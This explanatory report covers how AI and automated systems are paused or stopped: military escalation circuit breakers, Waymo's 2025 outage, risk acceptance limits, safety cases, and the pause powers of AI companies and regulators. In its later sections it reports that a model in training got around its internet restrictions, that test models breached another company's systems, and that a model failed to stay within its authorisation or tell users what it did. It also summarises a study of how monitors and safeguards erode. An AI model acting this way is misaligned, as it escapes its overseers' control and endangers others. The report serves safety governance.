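The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes the same approach for military AI, because opposing systems might respond to each other so quickly that a skirmish becomes a war before commanders understand what is happening. A treaty would define a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, a mechanism built into every side's AI systems would pause or scale back offensive operations. Surveillance would continue so that commanders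 could see what was going on.

The proposal acknowledges that nobody controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its own market, and that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the threshold. To address the second problem, it suggests including subtler kinds of aggression in the measure. A defender might still lose some engagements, which the proposal describes as acceptable in order to avoid a larger war.

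Trust seems an even bigger obstacle. Each army would have to believe that the other's circuit breaker worked and would stay switched on. The proposal cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but inspectors can count chemical shells, whereas an army could disable a software limit overnight. An enemy might also deliberately trigger the pause just before an attack. The idea looks more practical within one country's forces, where a single command could test the mechanism and enforce its use.

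### When stopping is dangerous

Operators can usually pause a trade or training run safely, but they can't pause an aircraft in flight. If its autopilot fails, a pilot or a simpler controller has to fly it until it lands, which may take hours over an ocean. Similarly, a hospital pump that supplies a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure shouldn't switch off whenever its software detects an error. It might be better for the pump to continue at the last approved rate and alert a nurse.

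Road vehicles can stop, but a stationary shuttle may block an ambulance or be hit from behind, and the danger grows when many stop at once.

This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

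Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As the outage continued, the company paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

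It is easy to see how a queue like this gets out of hand. Suppose 500 shuttles are on the road and each normally asks one question every two hours, which makes 250 questions an hour. Five operators who can each answer 120 an hour cope easily. In a power cut, each moving shuttle asks three questions an hour. The operators can still answer only 600, which is enough to keep 200 shuttles moving. The other 300 stand in the road, and each waits about half an hour for an answer. (All these figures are illustrative.)

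The city could require 13 operators instead of five, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of questions by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Those checks are less useful than they appear, since three weeks later in Austin a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. Waymo's account includes no figures on how often the checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety.

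The rule for switching to a fallback applies to fleets as well as single vehicles. The order to park has to go out while the shuttles can still reach the kerb, because once traffic blocks the streets they can only stop where they are. The shuttle company could give the order automatically when, say, 30 shuttles are waiting for an answer.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network, and the shuttles would then receive neither the operators' answers nor the order to park. They would need to find a safe place to stop without help, and the city should test this with the network switched off before it allows 1,000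 of them on its streets.

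## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The shuttle team has reduced most of the hazards on its list but eliminated few. It has bounded the risk from some of those that remain, but has only an opinion about the others. Somebody has to compare the remaining risk with a limit and decide whether 1,000 shuttles may go into service. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they can't calculate the limit, because it depends on how much harm people will accept in return for a bus service.

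The word "safe" tends to hide this problem. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) points out that engineers use "safe" for a risk low enough to tolerate, while the general public may take it to mean no risk at all. The city and the shuttle company could both promise a safe fleet but mean different levels of risk.

### Four ways to set a limit

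Civil aviation uses a number. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and this limit applies separately to each way an aircraft can fail. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

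0.0000001 / 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

The city's target of one fatal event in 10 million hours covers all causes together, so it is closer to aviation's standard than it looks from the figures alone.

British safety law mostly sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk. A company must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means adopting every safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose better cameras for the remote operators would cost $2 million a year and prevent one death every ten years, or $20 million per death prevented. If the city values preventing a death at $10 million, the cameras cost twice as much as their benefit is worth. That is hardly a gross disproportion, so the company should probably buy them. This rule still applies after the fleet has met its target, though a company can weaken it by exaggerating what safety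 measures cost.

The usual phrase for acceptable safety in cars is "absence of unreasonable risk". Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can control it. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, observe that the standard contains no explicit limit on risk. This mattered less while a driver could overrule the machine, because the driver's ability served as the reference. The shuttle has no driver, and European rules for driverless vehicles leave the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria.

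Those rules do include a comparison with human drivers. As Nolte and colleagues explain, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Much depends on which human the city has in mind. If the shuttles average 10 miles an hour, the fleet covers 20 million miles a year, and average American drivers would cause about 0.22 fatal events over that distance at the 2013 rate. Some of those drivers were drunk or asleep. Suppose careful, sober drivers are four times safer (this factor and the shuttles' speed are illustrative):

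| Limit | Fatal events allowed per year in the fleet |
|---|---|
| One per billion hours, for a single kind of failure | 0.002 |
| The same limit for 100 kinds of failure | 0.2 |
| The city's target | 0.2 |
| Average American driver | 0.22 |
| Careful, sober driver | about 0.05 |

A fleet that exactly met the city's target would match the average driver and fail the European test.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) excludes human performance as a measure of acceptable risk for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. The objection applies to shuttles too. A fleet could prevent many of the crashes that tired drivers cause and still run over children at bus stops, which careful drivers rarely do. But it would be hard to defend a fleet that killed more people than the drivers it replaced, so human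 performance is still useful as a minimum standard.

### One hazard in the military's matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a procedure that ends with an official accepting the risk. It doesn't govern city shuttles, but it shows how a hazard becomes a decision. Take hazard H1, in which a shuttle moves past a school bus that is loading or unloading children. Suppose the team estimates that H1 will kill someone once in 10 million hours, and that each shuttle will serve for four years, or 8,000 hours. (These figures are illustrative.)

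1. Severity: the hazard could kill someone, so it is Catastrophic, the highest of four categories. That category also covers permanent total disability and losses of $10 million or more.
2. Probability: one shuttle has a chance of 8,000 in 10 million, or one in 1,250, of causing such a death in its lifetime. The fleet would average 0.8 deaths over the four years. This fits the level called Remote, which means unlikely for one vehicle but reasonable to expect somewhere in a fleet.
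3. Risk level: a Catastrophic severity and a Remote probability give a Serious risk.
4. Acceptance: an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, must accept the risk before the program exposes anyone to it.

The ranks come from the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). For a catastrophic hazard they are:

| Probability | Risk level | Who must accept it |
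|---|---|---|
| Frequent, Probable or Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive, such as a military service's head of acquisition |
| Remote | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| Improbable | Medium | Program manager |

Using an hourly probability by mistake can lower the rank. The Improbable level generally means less than one in a million, and one in 10 million per hour looks smaller than that. A team that used the hourly figure would call H1 Improbable, and the program manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, could accept it. To address this, Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of rules for an Air Force test centre, requires a stated exposure period for every probability.

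Uncertainty can raise a risk's rank. After a first year without a fatal event, the fleet's 95% upper bound would still be 15 times the target. If the team used that bound instead of its estimate, it would expect an average of 12 deaths in four years, and the risk would be High. The matrix doesn't distinguish between an estimate and a bound. It also rates each hazard separately, so if H2 and H3 were as likely as H1 to kill someone, all three would be rated Serious, though their combined risk would be three times the city's target.

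Another of Arnold's rules puts the chance of human error in safety-critical tasks at between one in 1,000 and one in 10. Analysts therefore can't rate the probability below level C (Occasional in MIL-STD-882E) if a person is one of the main safeguards. If the case for the shuttles relied on the remote operator to prevent H1, it would have to treat H1 as a High risk, however good the planner was.

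The team can instead try to reduce the risk. The order of preference is to remove the hazard, change the design, add protective devices, add warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. Keeping the shuttles off the road while school buses run would greatly reduce H1, but wouldn't count as eliminating it, because it depends on staff following the timetable and school buses sometimes run late.

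The 2012 edition is still current, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the latest version, and Arnold's rules of May 2026 also use that version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps and might recommend a new edition, 882F. The renamed Department of War's list, *DoW Issuances*, shows no amendments to the instruction that sets the ranks. But the Air Force renamed its program executive officers in July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*.

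### The safety case

A cell in a risk matrix gives only a conclusion, whereas a safety case also gives the reasons for it. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. It should also record doubts, which specialists call defeaters, and what the team did about each one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

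People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published example for AI that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no such argument. For the shuttle, evidence that operators judged 99% of plans correctly supports a claim of safety only if the team can also argue that the remaining 1% won't coincide with the planner's mistakes.

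The shuttle's main claim might be that the fleet, on its approved routes and at its approved hours, will cause at most one fatal event in 10 million hours. The argument is that the hazard list covers the serious dangers, that something controls each of them, and that the controls rarely fail together. Part of the case might look like this, with illustrative results from the earlier steps:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Should it block approval? |
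|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list has no major gap | Separate analyses by two teams | Neither team knows every street | No, if residents review the list |
| The shuttle stops for a stationary obstacle in view | Proof of the brake rule; brake tests on a wet track | Nobody has run the 30,000 approaches needed to test the camera's 2-metre limit | Yes |
| The two sensors rarely miss the same pedestrian | Trials with dummies | About 16 joint misses a year, nearly all in the worst 1% of conditions | Yes, for those conditions |
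| The shuttle waits for a school bus that is unloading | Searches in simulation; a second model that reviews plans | The reviewer misses 30% of the planner's dangerous plans | Yes, while school buses run |
| The fleet can park without the mobile network | None | An earthquake could strand every shuttle | Yes |
| The rate of fatal events meets the target | A clean record from the prototypes | The record is far too short | Not by itself |

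At the bound of sixteen joint misses a year, the shuttles would reach the target of 0.2 fatal events if one miss in 80 were fatal. The company has no evidence that the proportion is that low, and a pedestrian whom neither sensor detects is in serious danger. The city can therefore refuse to approve the shuttles for thick fog and still allow them to run on clear days.

The last row is different because nobody can collect 30 million clean hours before launch. Requiring them would in effect ban driverless vehicles. But the company could run the 30,000 approaches, or switch off the network in a test, within months. A reasonable rule is to block approval if a doubt would defeat the main claim and the team could have settled it but hasn't. If nobody could settle it before launch, the city can limit the harm by starting with 20 shuttles. This works only if a small deployment can do little harm.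 If a single failure could kill thousands, the inability to test for it is a reason to refuse approval.

A safety case can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI risk this, because they consist mostly of arguments that a finished model did nothing bad in tests. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, although they also test it against bird strikes. The city should therefore ask for a first version of the safety case before the company trains the planner, and a revision after every major change.

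### Thresholds for general-purpose AI

The shuttles have fixed routes and hours, so the city can set a risk limit per hour of operation. The uses of a general-purpose language model aren't fixed in this way, and several of the companies that build the most advanced models use capability thresholds instead. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company commits to strengthening its safeguards before going further if a model reaches the threshold.

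A capability threshold covers severity but not probability, the two factors in the military's matrix. Testers can find out whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but not how many people will try one or how often they will succeed. Companies have a practical reason for leaving probability out, since they can test an ability before release, when the number of future attackers is largely guesswork. But the resulting threshold doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

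Khlaaf and Myers West complain that companies claim their models won't cause a large-scale catastrophe without defining "large-scale catastrophe" or giving a number. They contrast this with safety integrity levels, a scale that engineers use for protective systems. At the strictest level, the system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts could estimate the missing probability. They split the risk into the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark. With illustrative figures:

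| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $144 million |

Because the experts are unsure, the analysts represent each answer as a range of values with probabilities. A computer then draws from all the ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total. That distribution can be very wide. If each of the three factors that changed could be half or double its estimate, the expected damage with AI could range from $18 million to $1.15 billion.

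*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks, using scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It reports the result as a proportional increase in expected harm over the baseline, and examines how much of that increase comes from more effective attacks, more frequent attacks and a different choice of targets. It also compares estimates from human experts and language models. Language models make the figures easier to update, but a panel of them may all make the same mistakes.

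A model like this can help a company decide which safeguard would prevent the most damage. It can't determine whether to release an AI system, because nobody has agreed that even the baseline of $50 million a year is acceptable.

### Numbers for events that have never happened

Analysts can use past attacks to estimate the risk of a cyberattack, but there are no past cases of an AI system helping to kill a million people or escaping its developer's control. The case against giving numbers for such events is that a guess looks like a measurement once it is in a table. A company could also adjust a dozen guesses until the total fell below its limit, and nobody could prove the company wrong. Even calculations about ordinary hardware can be far off, as the earlier aircraft battery example showed.

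A decision made without numbers still accepts some level of risk. Suppose a company releases a model after its directors agree that the chance of a disaster with a million deaths is "low". The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year if "low" means one in 100 per year, but one death a year if it means one in a million. The directors may have agreed on the word with different figures in mind. Under Arnold's rules, analysts may not leave out a hazard just because they can't quantify it, and MIL-STD-882E has verbal levels of probability for cases without data.

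The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone knows what level of risk the company has accepted. A rough range may still be enough to decide. The company should stop if the risk exceeds the limit even on the most optimistic assumptions that experts will defend, and it can proceed if the risk stays below the limit even on the most pessimistic ones. For the worst disasters, the range will often include the limit, and more calculation may not narrow the range. Someone then has to decide whether to give the benefit of the doubt to the company or to the people it would put at risk.

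### Who bears the risk and who sets the limit

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, thought the technical expert's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West use his work to argue that elected representatives and regulators should set the limit on acceptable risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people normally accept in daily life.

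An average like this can hide a risk that falls mainly on a few people. Suppose the city has a million residents and the target allows 0.2 deaths a year, or one a year per 5 million residents. If half of those deaths were among 2,000 children who use school buses along the routes, each child's risk would be one in 20,000 a year. That is 250 times the average and half of Starr's upper limit, even though the fleet meets the target.

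In the US military, a "user representative" who speaks for some of the people exposed must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The representative ranks as high as the official who accepts the risk, and during tests comes from the organisation responsible for the people exposed. Civilians near a weapon have no such representative, though the Department of Defense planned the 2023 amendment partly to include civilian harm in safety reviews.

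For general-purpose AI, the developer typically chooses the thresholds and profits from the release, while others bear much of the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military use is making this worse. They say AI companies and their allies cite an arms race with China to justify deploying AI quickly, which weakens limits that earlier generations set during a real nuclear arms race. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated models by general capabilities instead of safety in a particular use. A unit for rapid experimentation followed it. They also warn that lower military standards can spread to civilian systems.

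Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a general capability test can't show whether a targeting aid is safe enough. But the military's written limits haven't changed, and a program that follows MIL-STD-882E must still refer a serious catastrophic hazard to a senior official. Those limits could weaken in practice if programs left AI components out of the analysis, or if officials accepted High risks more readily because they feared falling behind. Outsiders would struggle to detect either change, because companies keep their systems secret and the military classifies how it uses them, as Khlaaf and Myers West note.

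The city has fewer reasons for secrecy. It could publish its limit before the company reports any results, so nobody can adjust the limit to fit them. It could also make the school district the user representative and require the district's written agreement before accepting a Serious or High risk to children.

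## Who can stop work inside an AI company

A limit on risk protects people only if somebody can stop the work when the risk exceeds it. With the most advanced AI models, that person usually works for the company building them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for handling severe risks, which cover dangerous abilities and safeguards in some detail but are less clear about who can order a halt.

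### Who decides on paper

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It provides for a roadmap of safety work, Risk Reports on the company's models, and outside review of those reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi examined version 3.0, from February, and identified four veto points for big advances in capability: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so thezvi concludes that the arrangement depends mainly on trust.

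Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

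OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with its duties under Californian and European law. It mainly covers models OpenAI has released, and includes internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is weaker than saying they must be.

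The rules for training are more specific. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argues that no frontier run of reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. The procedure, as described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, works like this:

1. The training team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a run.
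2. Another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. The research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.

A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts towards their performance review. OpenAI describes these rules as early guidelines and is still developing them into a framework.

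*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, proposes giving vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management. This seems sensible, because the three people on OpenAI's list all work for the same chief executive.

Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan for any model that reaches a warning threshold.

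### A company mapped from its documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) treated documents like these as the design of a safety system and looked for missing parts. They used the three companies' frameworks, risk reports, other company publications and legislation to describe a generic developer whose staff use an AI coding agent on the company's own software. This developer has reasonable safeguards, including logging, human review of code and restricted environments for at least some agents. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

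Carlucci and colleagues analysed the documents using System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that exist mainly as a written plan. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for it, and whether the controllers coordinate. On the first pass, the researchers used only the frameworks and the law, and recorded every gap instead of guessing what filled it. On the second, they compared the resulting requirements with evidence such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

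The first pass produced about 50 findings. Monitoring was the best-described part of the company, and the questions there were mostly about quantities, such as whether an alert within 30 minutes is soon enough for a fast-acting agent. The management layers had larger gaps. Four jobs had no named holder:

- keeping the rules on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries;
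- pausing, restricting or rerouting work;
- reporting incidents.

California law requires the assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them. The documents named an official who could allow temporary use of a model before its audit, but nobody who could scale back deployment. An employee who wants to withdraw a model might therefore have to find out during an emergency whom to ask.

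The STPA analysis added the problem of stopping too late. In one scenario, the safety team correctly concludes that an agent should be shut down, but the company takes so long to decide that the agent does the damage first. In another, a warning sits in a queue. OpenAI's slow manual shutdown in September resembled the first scenario.

The third method, FRAM, showed how safeguards could weaken together without any of them breaking. The same policies set the developers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. As the agent writes more code, staff grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and spend less time on each review. Each adjustment is reasonable, but staff make all of them under the same pressure to work faster.

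Suppose a dangerous change has to get past four safeguards, each of which independently misses 10% of such changes. One in 10,000 gets through. If workload raises every miss rate to 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through, although no single safeguard looks much worse. The number would be higher still if the safeguards shared blind spots.

Carlucci and colleagues found three other ways for safeguards to lose their value:

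- A new model can replace the old one overnight, while the monitors remain tuned to the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of examining the code independently.

The study rests on public documents, so it can't show that a real company has nobody in charge of pausing. Carlucci and colleagues say that such a person may exist without the company disclosing it. FRAM is also meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They didn't rank the results by likelihood or severity because they lacked the data.

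Even so, the gap matters to anyone outside the company who has to rely on its promises. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summary figures, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, and giving the full data to a confidential auditor. The auditor could then also see how many exceptions to the rules had built up and how old they were.

### Anthropic's changed promise

In September 2023, Anthropic made what was then the clearest pause commitment of the three companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the commitment as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

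Version 3.0 removed this on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing an automatic trigger with more flexible responses. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

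The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might achieve little. Its rivals would carry on, and companies less worried about safety would then build the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn them into law, but this only partly happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

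This is a serious argument, but an exception for competition removes much of the promise's value. A company is most tempted to take risks when a rival is ahead, which is when the exception applies. If every developer adopted the same exception, the least cautious one could release a dangerous model and free the others to follow. Somebody also has to judge whether a rival's model is comparable, and a company has an interest in the answer.

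In another post on the policy, thezvi adds that people had relied on the old promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. thezvi also credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it had to choose between the promise and a model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026, twice.

| | August | September |
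|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models under test had breached another company's systems, and a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | A model in training got around its internet restrictions |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for some work | 20 September to 1 October |
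| Condition for restarting | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attempts to break the system |

OpenAI explained both decisions but identified the decision-maker only as "we," so outsiders can't tell whether the chief executive, a safety team or the board had the final say.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing anything that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. Some work had resumed by August 18, when OpenAI announced that month's measures, but its largest planned run remained on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller ones, and many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments.

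Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that teams could not proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took. This is a good rule because the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe, rather than others having to prove that it is dangerous.

The August rules made the safety, security and research teams jointly responsible for pausing work after an unresolved alert. This may have contributed to the confusion over the September run, since each team could wait for another to act.

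Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. When this turned out to be false, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused its other work on models of that class. This is how a safety case should work, because a false assumption undermines every decision that depends on it. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model.

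The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the incident. It also published its safety-case guidelines and later announced Control Room. A model now also needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave up less by cancelling than it might have, because the previous Astra model was less than a month old.

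OpenAI can evidently stop expensive work when its leaders want to. But both pauses came after incidents, and OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

### Rivals, shareholders and staff

A company that pauses gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company was stopping altogether. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI had heavy costs and that both companies were moving toward stock market listings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

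Kroll and colleagues write that commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem on the 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, although the MAX version differed in important ways. An AI company could similarly argue that a new model is safe because the last one was.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, but its new shareholders can't easily vote out managers who decide to pause work. According to Fortune's October account of the company's stock-market filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees can't hold company stock directly. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

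This protects cautious managers from impatient investors, though investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it harder to raise money for computing. It protects reckless managers just as well, because ordinary shareholders could not outvote the founders if the founders wanted to continue a dangerous project. The trust could replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a training run.

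Employees usually learn about a dangerous model before shareholders or the public do. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

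Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So Anthropic was willing to pause release even though it hadn't made a binding promise to. But pausing general release doesn't by itself stop training or use by the company's own staff, and Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios all take place inside the company. Anthropic had told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

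### What NASA tried after Columbia

Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the organisation failed to act on what they knew. Kroll and colleagues use the case to argue for senior safety posts and for rewarding employees who are habitually critical.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle programme should no longer be able to waive its own technical requirements. It recommended giving that power solely to an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

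Under this arrangement, the programme can't launch if it departs from a requirement without permission, so an engineer with doubts doesn't need to persuade anyone to stop the launch. OpenAI's safety cases work similarly, since any of three leaders can withhold approval for a training run. But two of them, the research lead and the chief scientist, are also responsible for making progress, which is the conflict that the Columbia board wanted to remove. The head of safety comes closer to NASA's model, provided that the managers of the training run don't control that person's budget or career.

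An AI company can't fully copy NASA's arrangement. Congress funds NASA's headquarters, while an AI company pays its safety staff from revenue and investment that a long pause might reduce.

Some industries also give ordinary employees the right to stop work. The US Department of Energy's safety rules, for example, allow contractors' workers to stop a job when they discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard. The person who notices the problem can act at once, and managers decide later whether to restart. In OpenAI's September incident, this right would have allowed the first reviewer to end the run within minutes of the alert. A mistaken stop would have wasted some computing time, which is much less harmful than letting a dangerous run continue.

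Stop-work rights help less against the gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe. An employee who sees one more exception to a monitoring rule has no obvious reason to stop work, because the danger comes from the hundreds of exceptions before it. Someone with NASA-style independence would need to review all the exceptions together and have the power to refuse the next one.

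## Powers of regulators and armed forces to stop a system

A government can order a stop that a company's managers can't overrule. As of December 2026, however, most such powers cover the use of finished products, and hardly any cover the training of AI models. How quickly officials use these powers depends on what they know, as two civil cases show.

### The 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Another nearly new MAX had crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189. China's aviation regulator ordered its airlines to ground the MAX on 11 March. European regulators followed on 12 March, while the acting head of the US regulator, the FAA, said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two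 flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

China's regulator considered two crashes of a new aircraft within five months sufficient reason to ground it, while the FAA first wanted data connecting the crashes. Waiting for such data avoids grounding a fleet over a coincidence, but passengers bear the risk while investigators look for a connection. China's approach seems better when a shared design fault is plausible and airlines have other aircraft to fly.

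The two days between the orders probably mattered less than the four months between the crashes. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA had already warned pilots about the fault. It had the power to stop the MAX, but it judged the risk acceptable while Boeing worked on new software and let the aircraft keep flying.

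The grounding stopped flights but not development or production, and Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training. China approved the changes a year later, and its airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or run driverless cars on the state's roads. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. It can also ask a company to reduce its operations instead of stopping them. In August 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

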